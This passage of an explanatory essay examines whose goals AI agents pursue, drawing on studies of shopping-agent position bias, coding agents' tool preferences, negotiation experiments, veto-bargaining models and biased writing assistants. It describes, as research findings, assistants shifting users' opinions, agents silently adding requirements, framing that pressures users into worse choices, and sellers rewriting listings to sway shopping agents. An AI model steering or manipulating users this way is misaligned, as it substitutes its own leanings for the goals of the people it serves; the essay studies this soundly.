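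They find alignment easier to estimate from a sample of outcomes than capability, because estimating capability requires comparing those outcomes with results the machine could have achieved. An observer may never see those results if the machine's skill never changes. But their method assumes that the observer knows what each sampled outcome is worth to both the person and the machine. Nobody can look up what a ticket is worth to a booking agent, and an observer who has to infer it from the agent's purchases faces Armstrong and Mindermann's problem again.

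In practice, a tester can instead remove the difficulty and see whether the choice changes. If both agents get a complete list of tickets with every stop marked, D should switch to the short stop while C keeps buying from its airline. Correcting the misread arrival date in the earlier flight example worked the same way.

The observer still has to decide how much each outcome counts when comparing preferences. The traveller and agent C agree that the overnight wait is the worst ticket, and that agreement accounts for all of C's alignment score. An observer who thinks nobody would buy that ticket, and gives it almost no weight, will get a score close to 0. Sourbut and colleagues also assume that the person delegates completely. Their model doesn't cover a traveller who chooses from a list the agent has drawn up, because she makes part of the decision herself.

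Another way to tell a failed attempt from a different aim is to find out what the agent believed. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave a language model, GPT-OSS-20B, text mazes that it could see in full and had to cross one step at a time to reach a goal square. They also trained a second program to reconstruct the model's map of the maze, including the walls, the goal and the model's own position, from its internal activity. The reconstructions were about 70% accurate and usually placed the goal close to its true position.

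On average, 57.9% of the model's wrong moves would have been right in the maze as reconstructed, ranging from 37.4% in the most maze-like grids to 88.4% in some of the more open ones. Many of its failures therefore seem to come from an inaccurate map rather than a failure to pursue the goal. Arghal and colleagues could not reliably change the model's moves by altering its internal activity at single points, so they haven't shown that it was using the map they found.

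This kind of evidence matters because gaps between an agent's beliefs and the world limit what we can infer about its goals from its behaviour. Arghal and colleagues cite *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) for a proof of this. They add that experiments can in principle identify a goal from behaviour, but only under strong assumptions, including that the agent pursues its goal perfectly. They think these assumptions are unlikely to hold for language models.

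The model also behaved in ways that a blurred map doesn't obviously explain. In some mazes it had to collect a key to open a door, and it always did. When the researchers removed the door, making the key useless, the model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards it. When two equally short routes led to the goal and only one had a key on it, the model picked up the key in 67% of runs, though its instructions gave it no reason to prefer that route. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model had learned in training to associate keys with progress in games, and that the goal in its instructions didn't always override this association.

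## How much the model's own tendencies change the result

The model in the maze took a few extra steps to collect keys it didn't need. A similar quirk in a shopping agent would cost the user money. One half of the swap test measures how much the model influences a purchase by changing the model while keeping the request the same.

Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, did this in a mock online shop. The agent saw eight products in two rows of four and had to choose one to buy. The listings came from Amazon and covered eight kinds of product, from toothpaste to washing machines. The researchers asked the agent for a good product of a given kind, said the customer had no particular requirements, and told it to judge what would suit a typical person.

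When choosing a fitness watch, Claude Sonnet 4 picked the Fitbit Inspire 45% of the time, while GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash picked it about 25% of the time. The researchers shuffled the products between trials, so the Fitbit's position doesn't explain the gap. If 1,000 customers asked for a good fitness watch, at least about 200 of them would get a different one from Claude than from GPT-4.1. None of them could fairly say the agent had disobeyed, because every watch in the shop fitted the request.

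### A preference for the top row

In further trials, Allouah and colleagues randomly varied each product's position, price, rating, number of reviews and labels such as "Sponsored". They used the agents' choices to estimate a score, U, that adds up the effects of a product's features. The probability that an agent chooses product j out of eight is

P(j) = exp(U_j) / [exp(U_1) + … + exp(U_8)]

For GPT-4.1, a product scores 1.045 more in the top row than in the bottom row, and 1.122 more in the first column than in the fourth. A product at the top left therefore scores 2.167 more than an identical one at the bottom right. This makes the agent about 8.7 times (exp(2.167)) as likely to buy the one at the top left.

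The same calculation, for a page of eight identical products, gives the shares below for all three models. An agent that ignored position would choose each place 12.5% of the time and the bottom row 50% of the time.

| Model | Top row, 1st column | Top row, 2nd | Top row, 3rd | Top row, 4th | Whole bottom row |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 11% | 27% | 23% | 15% | 23% |
| GPT-4.1 | 37% | 12% | 12% | 12% | 26% |
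| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 13% | 8% | 20% | 17% | 41% |

Telling the agents to ignore position did not significantly reduce its effect. The effect also persisted when the researchers replaced the web page with a plain ranked list of product data, so the way the models read images can't be the whole cause. When Google replaced a preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, the model's preference switched from the bottom row to the top, and sales shifted between products. A customer who gave the same agent the same request before and after the update could have received different products.

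Other instructions worked much better. When the researchers described the customer as price-sensitive, the agents gave more weight to price, although the position effects remained. When the instruction set a budget or named a colour or brand, the newest models almost always bought a product that met the condition. The 45% and 25% figures come from a request that stated no preferences, so they don't show how much the models would differ for a customer who had some.

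Some of the agents' choices were mistakes. In one test, the products were identical except that one was rated 0.1 stars higher. Claude Sonnet 4 failed to choose it 28.7% of the time, and GPT-4.1 about 15% of the time. A buyer would have no reason to prefer a lower-rated copy of the same product. The agents also made fewer of these errors when the difference in ratings was larger, as we would expect from a buyer who wants the better product but sometimes fails to spot it.

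### Labels that sway agents more than people

Sellers can influence an agent through the words around a product as well as the product's position. Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, built a program called ABxLab that alters web pages before an agent reads them. The agent had two similar products open in separate tabs and had to buy one. In some trials the program added a line under one product's name, such as a claim that it was a best seller, a limited edition or recommended by experts, an offer of free shipping, or a notice that a newer version was available.

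Cherep and colleagues ran more than 80,000 trials on 17 models and had 30 people make 50 of the same choices each. A nudge of this kind changed the people's chance of choosing a product by 9.9 percentage points. A lower price changed it by 9.4 points, a higher rating by 5 and the order of the products by 4. For the models, the largest of these effects was more than 90 points.

These numbers don't measure how strong an agent's preferences are. If an agent always buys the cheaper of two nearly equal products, price has the largest possible effect, even if the agent would pay more for a slightly better rating. Averaging over 30 people also partly cancels out their differing preferences, whereas a single model may apply the same preference in every trial. And some of the added lines are good reasons to buy or not to buy, since free shipping saves money and a customer may well want the newer version.

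By contrast, Imas (2026), in *Human persuasion tricks may not work on AI agents*, previewed unpublished research in which most of the techniques firms use to attract people's attention and influence their choices failed on AI agents. The two findings may be about different techniques. Cherep and colleagues added plain statements about a product, which a language model reads like any other text, while much of what catches a person's eye on a shopping site is colour, size and movement. It is hard to judge whether this explains the difference until Imas and his co-authors publish.

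### Which tools coding agents pick

The shopping experiments used models from 2025, and the Gemini update shows how quickly a particular preference can change. Three studies from 2026 used newer models to test which products coding agents choose. When a developer asks an agent to add payments or a database to her program, it usually has several products to choose from and may install one before she has thought about the alternatives.

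In *What Claude Code Actually Chooses*, Ong and Vikati (2026) gave Claude Code 2,430 open-ended requests in four small software projects. A typical request was "add user authentication", and none named a tool. Ong and Vikati published the results through Amplifying, which sells private benchmarks to companies that make such tools. Amplifying gains if those companies worry about what agents choose, although it also reports results that are awkward for its customers.

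Some of the preferences were very strong. When Claude Code made a clear choice, it picked GitHub Actions in 94% of answers about automated testing and release, and Stripe in 91% of answers about payments. The three Claude models in the study had the same top pick in 18 of 20 categories once Ong and Vikati separated the programming languages. This agreement is weak evidence of the tools' quality, because the models learned from much the same data. Ong and Vikati acknowledge that they can't tell whether Claude Code picks a tool because it is good or because it appears often in that data. They also used Claude Code to read the answers and record the choices, which could have introduced errors.

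A month later, Amplifying's *What Codex Actually Chooses (vs Claude Code)* (2026) compared Claude Code with OpenAI's agent, Codex, on 12 categories of tool. The two agents had the same favourite in seven categories, and in six of those it was writing custom code instead of using an existing product.

The largest gap was in the choice of JavaScript runtime, the program that runs JavaScript code. Claude Code picked Bun, which Anthropic bought in December 2025, in 63% of its answers, and Codex picked it in 13%. For switching features on and off and testing them on users, Codex picked Statsig, which OpenAI owns, 27% of the time, and Claude Code never did.

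There is little evidence that each company has taught its agent to promote the company's own products, though a developer could reasonably suspect it. Such training would make the companies "shadow principals" in Stocker and Lehr's sense. Amplifying calls the gaps correlational and says documentation and training data could produce the same pattern. The Bun figures are based on 30 answers from each agent. Claude Code was running Opus 4.6, whose training data ends in August 2025 by Amplifying's account, so the model can't have learned about the purchase from that data. Anthropic could have influenced the model in some other way, or the model may have chosen Bun for the same reasons Anthropic did. Claude Code and Codex also have their own built-in instructions, so swapping one for the other changes more than the model.

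The third study, Amplifying's *What Fable Actually Chooses* (July 2026), repeated the February requests with two newer Claude models, Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, and found that they wrote their own code much more often. The second column below covers all categories, and the third covers only caching, which means storing results so that a program doesn't have to fetch or calculate them again.

| Model | Custom code, all categories | Custom code, caching |
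|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5 | 11% | 0% |
| Opus 4.5 | 11.8% | 27% |
| Opus 4.6 | 13.7% | 33% |
| Opus 4.8 | 20.5% | 46% |
| Fable 5 | 21.4% | 57% |

Given the same requests and projects, newer models left developers with more custom code to maintain and fewer outside services to pay for. Either approach might suit a given developer, but few would notice that the choice had changed because the model was updated.

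The project affected the choice of tool at least as much as the model did. Amplifying compared Fable's results with the February ones in 19 categories, and the favourite tool changed in six. Fable's own favourite changed from one project to another in 13 of 20 categories. Some of these changes were inevitable, since a testing tool written for Python is no use in a JavaScript project. Others were sensible. Fable usually sent email through an outside service when the project's host made it hard to send email directly, and usually wrote its own email code when the server could send it directly.

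### When the instructions matter more than the model

A negotiation experiment, *Agentic Interactions* (2026), points in the opposite direction. The economists Imas, Lee and Misra asked people to write instructions for AI agents that would haggle over a used Toyota Camry. Without a deal, the seller could trade the car in for $18,000 and the buyer could get one from a dealer for $22,000. Any price in between left both sides better off, so the agents were bargaining over how to split $4,000.

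Each participant wrote one set of instructions for buying and another for selling, and could test them in simulated negotiations as often as she liked. Her bonus was the average of her two agents' gains, divided by 1,000. If her selling agent got $21,000 and her buying agent paid $20,500, the gains were $3,000 and $1,500, so her bonus was $2.25.

This gave everyone the same goal, but the results varied at least as much as they did when people negotiated the same deal directly with one another. If the model determined how the bargaining went, the agents should have reached similar prices, apart from the random variation in any language model's output. The results also varied with who had written the instructions. A person whose agent did well against one opponent tended to do well against others.

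The identity of the two writers accounted for about 73% of the variation in outcomes, according to Bronevetsky's (2026) published notes on a talk by Imas. The text of the instructions, converted into numbers, accounted for 63%. Measured traits of the writers, including personality, gender and negotiating experience, accounted for about 17%. These figures overlap because the agents knew the writers only through the text. The measured traits explain only a little of why people wrote such different instructions.

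eLLMo's summary, *Human Heterogeneity in Agentic Markets*, gives sample sizes of 299 participants for the agents' negotiations and 304 for the human ones. eLLMo sells simulated shoppers, so it benefits if instructions turn out to matter more than models. According to the summary, the agents' outcomes had 16.5% more variance than the people's. Because variance is a squared quantity, the typical distance from the average was only about 8% greater. Agents and people differed more in how often they split the $4,000 equally, which happened in about 35% of the human deals and 14% of the agents'.

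Imas and colleagues also tried better models and reported "not much of a difference", which directly challenges the shopping results. Their 73% figure for the writers is a weaker challenge, because each experiment could find only the kind of variation it allowed. Allouah and colleagues gave every model the same words, while Imas and colleagues gave many writers the same model.

The result is also weaker evidence than it first appears that the goal belongs to the human. All the participants wanted as much of the $4,000 as they could get, so differences in goals can't explain the differences in outcomes. The participants contributed strategy. Imas and colleagues had asked them for a playbook that would work in many situations and had shown them examples of good and bad ones, so they were doing much of the planning that the watch buyers left to the agent. Someone who thinks the goal belongs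 to whoever makes the plan could accept the whole result and say that people made more of the plan in this experiment.

Other negotiation studies found that both the person writing the instructions and the model affected the results. In the competition behind *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025), people wrote and refined instructions for agents that then took part in more than 180,000 negotiations. Warmer agents tended to get better results, and a writer can make an agent warmer with a few sentences. But Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* describes research in which AI agents differed greatly in negotiating skill.

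Anthropic's *Project Deal* is the closest thing to a swap test in a real market. Participants told Claude in an interview what they wanted to trade, their asking prices and how they liked to negotiate. Their agents then bargained in four parallel markets. Two markets used only the company's larger model, Opus, and the other two mixed Opus with a smaller model, Haiku. According to Legal IT Insider's *Anthropic’s AI agent-to-agent marketplace experiment*, items sold for $3.64 more on average when an Opus agent sold them than when a Haiku agent did, and Opus agents paid $2.45 less as buyers. A broken folding bicycle sold for $65 with Opus and $38 with Haiku.

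The bicycle's owner wanted the same thing both times. Haiku may have got her $27 less because it bargained less well, not because it had a different aim. In Sourbut and colleagues' terms, this looks like a difference in capability, not alignment. Imas and colleagues may have found so little difference between models because the ones they compared were close in ability, or because a detailed playbook makes up for some of what a weaker model lacks.

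### What the request leaves unsaid

Differences in how much each task left open explain most of the conflict between the shopping and negotiation results. The formula that Allouah and colleagues used shows why. Suppose the traveller's agent is choosing between two tickets, one from airline X. Model A's tendency adds 0.8 to the score of X's ticket, and model B's subtracts 0.3. The tickets are otherwise equal, and any instruction that counts against X's ticket, such as a request to avoid long layovers, lowers its score by the same amount for both models.

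| Effect of the instruction on X's score | A buys from X | B buys from X | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69% | 43% | 26 points |
| −2 | 23% | 9% | 14 points |
| −5 | 1.5% | 0.5% | 1 point |

The models' tendencies are equally strong in the top and bottom rows, but they have little effect when the traveller has said something decisive, as when she asked planners A and B for the fastest flight.

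This fits what happened in the shop. The models chose different watches when given no preference, but nearly all bought a brand when it was named. An instruction to save money fell in between. It makes an agent more careful about price, but position could still determine which of two similarly priced products it picks. The coding requests specified a feature but not a tool, so the models could choose Bun. The car negotiators had a precise goal, and many had also written down how to pursue it.

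The folding bicycle is an exception, because the choice of model still changed the sale price even though the owner had specified an asking price and a negotiating style. A user's instructions can take a choice away from the agent, but they can't make it better at the rest of the task. More detailed instructions therefore protect a user more reliably from a model's tendencies than from its lack of skill.

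Giving the agent fuller instructions is also hard. The traveller didn't mention layovers because she didn't think of them. She could instead let the agent look at her past bookings and see that she has never accepted a layover of more than four hours. Ellis and Huang's experiment uses choices between lotteries to compare guiding an agent with a written statement of preferences and guiding it with a record of past choices. Lotteries are useful here because people often struggle to put their attitude to risk into words.

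Past choices are an incomplete guide too. If the traveller always flew in the morning, the agent can't tell whether she likes mornings or her employer chose the flights. This is a small example of Armstrong and Mindermann's problem. Her written statement could clear that up, so using both may work best.

An agent can also ask the developer questions and work out the requirements in conversation. In at least 136 of Ong and Vikati's 2,430 trials, Claude Code named no tool and asked a question, such as how much traffic the developer expected. In the great majority of trials, it picked a tool without asking.

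### Which tendencies look like goals

Most of the tendencies in these experiments are probably not goals, though they can still change the result. The clearest example is the preference for the top row. It persists when the customer objects, as the taxi driver's detours did, but the model is choosing a position on the page, and the product in that position changes with every shuffle.

The preference for the Fitbit is a more serious candidate because it persisted after the shuffling. But Claude Sonnet 4 may have been responding to the price, the number of reviews or something in the description, and might have chosen another brand with the same features. The blocking test would help, but Allouah and colleagues' shop did not allow for it. Each page had eight products and the agent could not leave the page, so if they had removed the Fitbit, the agent could not have looked for one elsewhere.

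Fable's own explanations give some evidence about why it often writes custom code. In one project it built a login system itself instead of using Supabase, because Supabase required an account that only the developer could open. It arranged the code so that she could switch to Supabase later by replacing a single file. All 16 of the caching systems it wrote came with a note naming Redis, a standard product, as the eventual replacement. These notes make more sense if Fable wrote custom code to get a feature working that day than if it was trying to avoid outside products. A model's account of its reasons may be inaccurate, so a better check would be to supply a Supabase account in advance and see whether Fable uses it.

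Claude Code's preference for Bun would be worth testing in the same way, by telling it that the company's servers can't run Bun. If it then recommends Node.js, the older runtime that Codex preferred, it probably picked Bun by default. If it instead proposes changing the servers, or adds a layer of software so that Bun will run, it is going to some trouble to keep Bun, and a developer would have reason to ask why.

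A model's tendencies can serve someone else's goal even when they serve none of its own. Allouah and colleagues had a seller's AI agent rewrite a product's description using data on competitors' sales, without changing the product. A single rewrite raised the product's market share significantly in a quarter of the experiments, and the average gain was between 2.5 and 6 percentage points, depending on which model did the shopping. The shopping agent was not trying to help that seller, but the seller had found out what the agent responds to. As a result, some customers who asked for a good product got the one the seller wanted them to buy.

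## How options, framing and drafts change what the human asks for

The agents in the mock shop bought whatever they chose. A careful customer could insist on seeing and approving each choice before the agent buys anything. That gives her what Aghion and Tirole call formal authority, and the goal seems to remain hers because nothing is bought without her consent. How much this authority protects her depends on what happens if she refuses.

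### Accepting a plan or refusing it

Political scientists studied this problem long before AI planners existed. *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978) models referendums on public spending. An official, such as a school superintendent, controls the agenda because nobody else can propose a budget. Voters can only accept or reject the proposal. If they reject it, a fallback fixed by law takes effect, which may be last year's budget or no money at all.

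In one of their examples, a highway department wants to replace an old bridge. The worse the old bridge is, the more the department can persuade voters to spend on the new one, even though the best size for the new bridge doesn't depend on the state of the old one. Voters who would all prefer a cheaper bridge may still approve an expensive one, because the only alternative is to keep the old bridge.

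The traveller can end up in the same position. Suppose tickets to Washington differ only in the length of the stopover, and there is one for every number of hours. Her ideal is 0 hours. The planner leans towards 8, perhaps because the airline it favours schedules connections that way. It shows her one ticket, which she can accept or refuse. Under the rule in Cameron and McCarty's *Models of Vetoes and Veto Bargaining* (2004), she accepts any ticket that is no further from her ideal than what she gets by refusing.

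Refusing might mean another evening of searching and perhaps missing the wedding. If that is as bad for her as a 10-hour stopover, she will accept anything up to 10, so the planner proposes 8 and gets it. If she has already found a ticket elsewhere with a 3-hour stopover, she will turn down anything longer, and the planner can get no more than 3. Writing *d* for the stopover that would be as bad as refusing,

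stopover she gets = the smaller of 8 and d

| Refusing is as bad as a stopover of | The planner proposes | Hours saved by her right to refuse |
|---|---|---|
| 3 hours | 3 hours | 5 |
| 6 hours | 6 hours | 2 |
| 8 hours | 8 hours | 0 |
| 10 hours | 8 hours | 0 |

The last column compares her ticket with the one the planner would have bought without asking, which has an 8-hour stopover. Once refusing is as bad as an 8-hour stopover, asking for her approval doesn't change which ticket she gets.

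She wants the same thing in every row. She accepts the ticket with the 8-hour stopover because it beats refusing, so her "yes" is poor evidence that she wanted a stopover that long. The planner's framing can also affect what she accepts. If she could easily have found a 3-hour stopover, but a message about the last two seats at this price makes refusing seem as bad as an 8-hour one, she will accept the 8-hour one.

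Cameron and McCarty point out that a proposer who knows exactly what the other side will accept never makes an offer that gets refused. They were writing about presidents, who may influence many bills through the threat of a veto they never use. Similarly, if the traveller has approved every plan for a year, we can't tell from her booking history whether the agent served her perfectly, her right to refuse limited what it proposed, or it got its way every time.

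Refusing repeatedly doesn't help the traveller either. Cameron and McCarty report a proof by Primo that a proposer who can return after each refusal makes the same offer. She would do better to improve her fallback. Romer and Rosenthal found that voters may be better off when the official can raise *some* tax without asking them, because a no vote then leaves them with a tolerable budget. Similarly, the traveller could tell her agent to book a particular 3-hour connection if she hasn't approved something else by Friday.

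This assumes that the planner knows what she would accept and uses that knowledge to bargain. An agent that only tends to favour one airline may do neither. If she refuses its 8-hour ticket, it may search again and come back with a 2-hour one. The model therefore gives an upper limit on how far a planner's bias could shift the outcome when the other person can only say yes or no.

### More options and the power to amend

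A second ticket helps a traveller only if she prefers it to the first. Suppose she wants a short stopover and the planner shows her a ticket with an 8-hour one. She will still take that ticket if the planner adds one with a 9-hour stopover, but she will switch if it adds one with a 5-hour stopover. A planner that knew her preferences and was designed to get a particular ticket chosen would fill the rest of the list with tickets she would like less.

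According to Kartik, Kleiner and Van Weelden (2020), in *Delegation in Veto Bargaining*, a planner that doesn't know what a traveller wants may do better by offering her a generous choice. Suppose the planner would like her to spend an extra $1,000 on a better hotel, and she spends nothing extra if she refuses. Her ideal amount is somewhere between $0 and $1,000. The planner knows only that smaller amounts are more likely, with the likelihood falling linearly to zero at $1,000. If the planner offers only the $1,000 upgrade, she accepts when her ideal is above $500, because it is then closer to $1,000 than to $0.

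| What the agent shows her | How often she accepts | Average spending |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 only | 25% | $250 |
| $667 only, its best single offer | 44% | $296 |
| Every amount up to $1,000 | 100% | $333 |

With the full list, she always spends exactly what she wants, and the agent also gets more than it would from any single offer. Kartik and colleagues prove that no other list would serve the proposer better when smaller ideals are more likely, as they are here.

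The agent offers the user a choice only because she might refuse a single offer. Kartik and colleagues find that the proposer offers less choice when the other side's wishes are likely to be close to its own, because refusal is then less of a threat. If the proposer knows her ideal exactly, the model reduces to Romer and Rosenthal's, in which the proposer does best with a single well-chosen offer. This is a problem for anyone who wants a personal agent, because the years of bookings that help it find a ticket the user will like would also help it work out how bad a ticket she will accept.

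Being able to amend the ticket protects her better than a longer list does. If she can change the 8-hour ticket into any other, she picks 0, and it no longer matters how bad refusing would be. Romer and Rosenthal draw a similar contrast with open competition, where others can put rival proposals to the vote and the official loses the advantage of controlling the agenda.

A reviewer can easily amend a language model's plan by typing "find me a shorter stopover", but only if she notices that the stopover is a problem and suspects that a shorter one exists. In the formal model, she always has this knowledge, but real reviewers may not.

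### What people do when they review a plan

He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025), in *Plan-Then-Execute*, had 248 people use an agent to do six simulated everyday tasks, such as setting an alarm, booking a return flight and paying off a credit card. The agent, which ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, an early OpenAI model, wrote a plan in numbered steps and then carried it out. Some participants could edit the plan, some could check and correct each action, some could do both and some could do neither. All participants said whether they trusted the plan to give the right result.

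Three of the plans were good and three had flaws. Between 73% and 97% of participants trusted the flawed plans, depending on the task and the group, and being able to edit the plans made no significant difference. Some of that trust was reasonable, since the agent got the right result 78% of the time when left alone with the credit card plan, which counted as flawed.

The currency task is stronger evidence. The customer wanted two exchanges, and the plan put both into one step, but the agent could take only one action per step. Of the participants who couldn't edit the plan, 80% to 89% trusted it, but the agent completed the task correctly for none of them. Editing raised the success rate to only 10% to 13%, even though a tutorial had explained the one-action rule.

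Of the 121 people who could edit plans, 104 changed at least one. On average, editing lowered plan quality slightly, from 3.8 to between 3.6 and 3.7 on a five-point scale, mostly because people introduced errors into correct plans. Having people check the agent's actions helped most with a trip to Japan, where the plan was fine but the agent often chose an itinerary that didn't match the request. Checking raised the success rate on that task from between 3% and 6% to about 22%.

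A newer model would presumably make fewer of these mistakes. The participants also had an easier job than the traveller in one way, because their instructions gave the correct result, whereas she would have to check the plan against wishes she had never written down. But she knows her own wishes, and the participants were working from a stranger's.

Reviewing the AI's plan is only one way to share the work. *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026) compared three kinds of AI help in a game where groups of three traded coloured chips. Each player had different private values for the colours. The 243 players each played three games, one with each kind of help, all provided by Gemini 2.5 Flash. An *advisor* suggested a move that the player could change, a *coach* commented on a move the player had drafted, and a *delegate* made the move without asking for approval. Players could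 also ignore the help and decide for themselves.

| Kind of help | Players who preferred it | Change in group's gains |
|---|---|---|
| Advisor | 44.0% | +0.006 |
| Coach | 15.2% | +0.026 |
| Delegate | 19.3% | +0.084 |

The last column gives gains as a share of the most a group could have gained. In an earlier study, 72 groups without AI averaged 0.537. The remaining 21.4% of players preferred no help. The delegate's improvement could still be due to chance, because it was no longer statistically significant after Zhu and colleagues corrected for testing three kinds of help (p = 0.10).

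Players usually kept the first draft of an offer, whether they or the advisor wrote it. When they asked the advisor for an offer, they sent it unchanged 70.6% of the time. With the coach, they kept their own first offer 69.5% of the time. This doesn't necessarily mean that players were careless, because the advisor's offers were often good and the coach may have liked many of the players' drafts.

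Zhu and colleagues fixed what each chip was worth, so the players' goals could not change during the game. Their results concern how a draft affects the way people pursue a goal. To find out whether a draft also affects the goal itself, researchers need a record of what people asked for and when they first asked for it.

### Who adds the requirements

Kim and colleagues, whose definition of a goal as an outcome and a set of requirements appeared at the start, built a program called CoTrace to produce such a record. Kim and colleagues use a language model to split each message in a conversation into small actions, such as making a request or supplying some code. It labels each action as shaping the goal, carrying out the work or doing neither. It then lists the requirements, including any that someone later revised or dropped, and scores how much each action influenced each requirement. The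 contribution of a party p, acting in a role ρ, to a requirement r is the sum of those scores:

M(p, ρ, r) = Σ I(a → r), over all of p's actions a in that role

The traveller who asked for a hotel room after seeing a nineteen-hour stop would get credit for stating the requirement, and the model would get some credit for the draft that prompted it. When the researchers checked samples by hand, CoTrace's judgements were more than 90% accurate.

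They ran it on 638 public conversations about programming, data analysis, writing and planning. The models did 96–99% of the execution but only 11–26% of the goal-shaping. On these figures, people mostly kept control of the goal. The models rarely set the overall aim, but they contributed more to the sub-goals and most to individual requirements, such as technical constraints and checks for errors. In data analysis, they eventually added more requirements than the users did.

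Users also voiced requirements that the model had prompted. In a small hand-coded sample, 60% of the model's influence on such requirements was indirect: something it had produced, such as a draft, led the user to ask for a change or an addition. This kind of influence accounted for 25.3% of the influential remarks in conversations with a model, compared with 14.8% in conversations between two people planning the same sort of trip.

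Kim and colleagues then ran simulations in which one language model played the user and another the assistant. With ordinary simulated users, the assistant created 30.65% of the requirements. Its share rose to 69.64% when users gave only vague directions, and to 51.47% when they asked open questions such as "could you look into those topics?" Within each of the two simulated settings, vague directions raised the share by less, 32 points in one and 18 in the other. Simulated users may also go along with an assistant more readily than people would. Still, the increase fits the shopping results, where models had the most influence over customers who stated no preference.

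The number of requirements created in a session had almost no correlation with the quality of the final work. The finished work met 75.1% of the assistant's own requirements and 62.7% of the user's. Much of this gap arose because the assistant fully met 35.3% of its requirements in the same turn it introduced them. This is efficient, but the user learns of these requirements only after the assistant has acted on them.

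The results for agents are harder to interpret. In records of real collaboration, chat assistants created 33% to 47% of the requirements, depending on the task, while agents that could act on their own created 5% to 18%. Similarly, in a simulation, assistants that had to send a message before using any tool created 42.9% of the requirements, compared with 24.5% for assistants that could use tools without sending one first. Kim and colleagues conclude that agents take less initiative in shaping goals, even though they act with more autonomy.

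Another explanation is that CoTrace counts only stated requirements. A chat assistant that writes "I'll leave out stopovers longer than four hours" has added a requirement, but if an agent applies the same filter without mentioning it, CoTrace records none, even though the traveller gets the same list of tickets. Of the messages the simulated agents sent, 70.8% reported work they had already done. So the lower figure may mean that agents influence the goal less, or that they influence it just as much but mention it less often.

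Researchers can't settle this from the conversations alone. They would have to examine the finished work, list every condition it meets that nobody mentioned, and repeat the task with a different planner to see which of those conditions change. This method would count the overnight layover as the agent's contribution to the trip, whereas CoTrace would record it as part of the execution.

People's own impressions can't replace such a test. Kim and colleagues asked ten frequent AI users to plan trips with a model and rate each side's contribution, before and after seeing CoTrace's analysis. The clearest change was in how they rated execution, where on a five-point scale they lowered their own share by 1.8 points and raised the model's by 0.5. Their ratings of how much the model shaped the goal changed by 1.6 points on average, but some rose and others fell, for a net drop of 0.4. Participants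 seem to have been unsure who had shaped the goal, rather than consistently inclined to underrate the model.

Nine of the ten participants said the analysis had shown them something they hadn't noticed. One agreed with the final plan but said, "I didn't necessarily make the micro decisions". This evidence is suggestive at best, because there were so few participants and they may have adjusted their ratings to match the scores on the screen.

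### Writing assistants that change opinions

Writing assistants can change people's opinions as well as what they write. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues asked 1,506 people to write about whether social media is good for society. Some wrote alone, and others used an assistant that the researchers had set up to favour one side. People with a biased assistant argued the favoured side more often, and in a survey afterwards their own opinions had also moved towards it.

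That assistant used GPT-3, which is now very old. Several of the same researchers tested this again with more than 2,500 people in *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues). Opinions again moved towards the assistant's side, and most participants didn't notice its bias. Warning them about the bias, before or after they wrote, did not remove the effect. The information in the suggestions did not fully explain the shift in opinions.

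These experiments apply the swap test to the human. The topic stayed the same, the researchers assigned each person an assistant at random, and the side the assistant favored helped predict what the person believed afterwards. But the researchers had deliberately built in the bias, and they measured opinions soon after the writing. A shift on a survey question is also much smaller than a change in what someone wants from life.

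*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study Anthropic took part in, analysed 1.5 million conversations from ordinary use of the company's Claude. The researchers looked for conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, lead her to value judgements that weren't really hers, or lead her to act against her own values. They called this potential for disempowerment, and found it in a severe form in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. It was more common in conversations about personal matters such as relationships. Sometimes Claude wrote an entire personal message, and the user appeared to send it word for word.

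The study measured only the potential for disempowerment, because transcripts rarely show what a user believed beforehand or did later. Users tended to give higher ratings to conversations with more of this potential. A user's satisfaction is therefore weak evidence that the goal stayed hers, for much the same reason that a year of approved bookings is.

### Learning what one wants and being steered

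A planner may help someone by changing what she asks for, since otherwise she would be limited to what she thought of first. Suppose the traveller asks for the cheapest flight, sees a draft that leaves at five in the morning, and realises that she would happily pay $60 to sleep longer. This new requirement is her own, even though the draft prompted it.

Part of the difference is what drives the change. *HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) draws on a theory that a person exercises agency only if one of her norms or values drives what she does. An arm spasm caused by Parkinson's disease isn't an exercise of agency, because none of her values drives it. To test whether models respect this condition, the benchmark uses invented users who must trade off a very unusual value, such as a concern for palindromes, against something conventional, such as money. A model does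 well if it accepts the unusual value and helps the user act on it, and badly if it steers her towards the conventional choice.

Sturgeon and colleagues tested 25 models on respecting unusual values and on five other kinds of behaviour, using language models to write the users' questions and score the answers. Support for human agency was low to moderate overall. Anthropic's models did best across the six behaviours but worst on respecting unusual values. The researchers chose such strange values partly so that a model's safety rules wouldn't affect the results. The test was also clearer than most real cases, because the user said what she valued. The traveller had never thought about five o'clock departures, so the agent had no stated value to respect or override.

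The swap test suggests how to tell, in a case like hers, whether she has *learned* what she wants or been *steered*. She has learned it if her new request depends on her own tastes and on what is available. Planners with different leans would then have led her to the same request, and a traveller who liked early starts would have left the same draft alone. She has been steered if her request follows the planner's lean, so that with the same tastes and tickets, a planner that leaned the other way would have left her asking for something else.

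Suppose a traveller consults two AI agents that favour rival airlines. If she ends up asking both for a flight after eight o'clock, she has learned something about her own preferences. But suppose both agents offer the same tickets, and she asks for the cheapest when one mentions the saving first and for the shortest journey when the other mentions the layover first. In that case, the framing decided what she asked for. By this standard, the writing assistants steered people, at least on average.

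A defender of the assistants might object that honest persuasion would fail the test too. A friend who loves trains may convince the traveller to go by rail, and a friend who loves flying might have convinced her to fly, though neither misled her. But if each friend argues for only one side, her decision depends on which of them she met, even if everything she heard was true. If she hears both sides and chooses the train whichever friend speaks first, she has learned something and is choosing for her own reasons.

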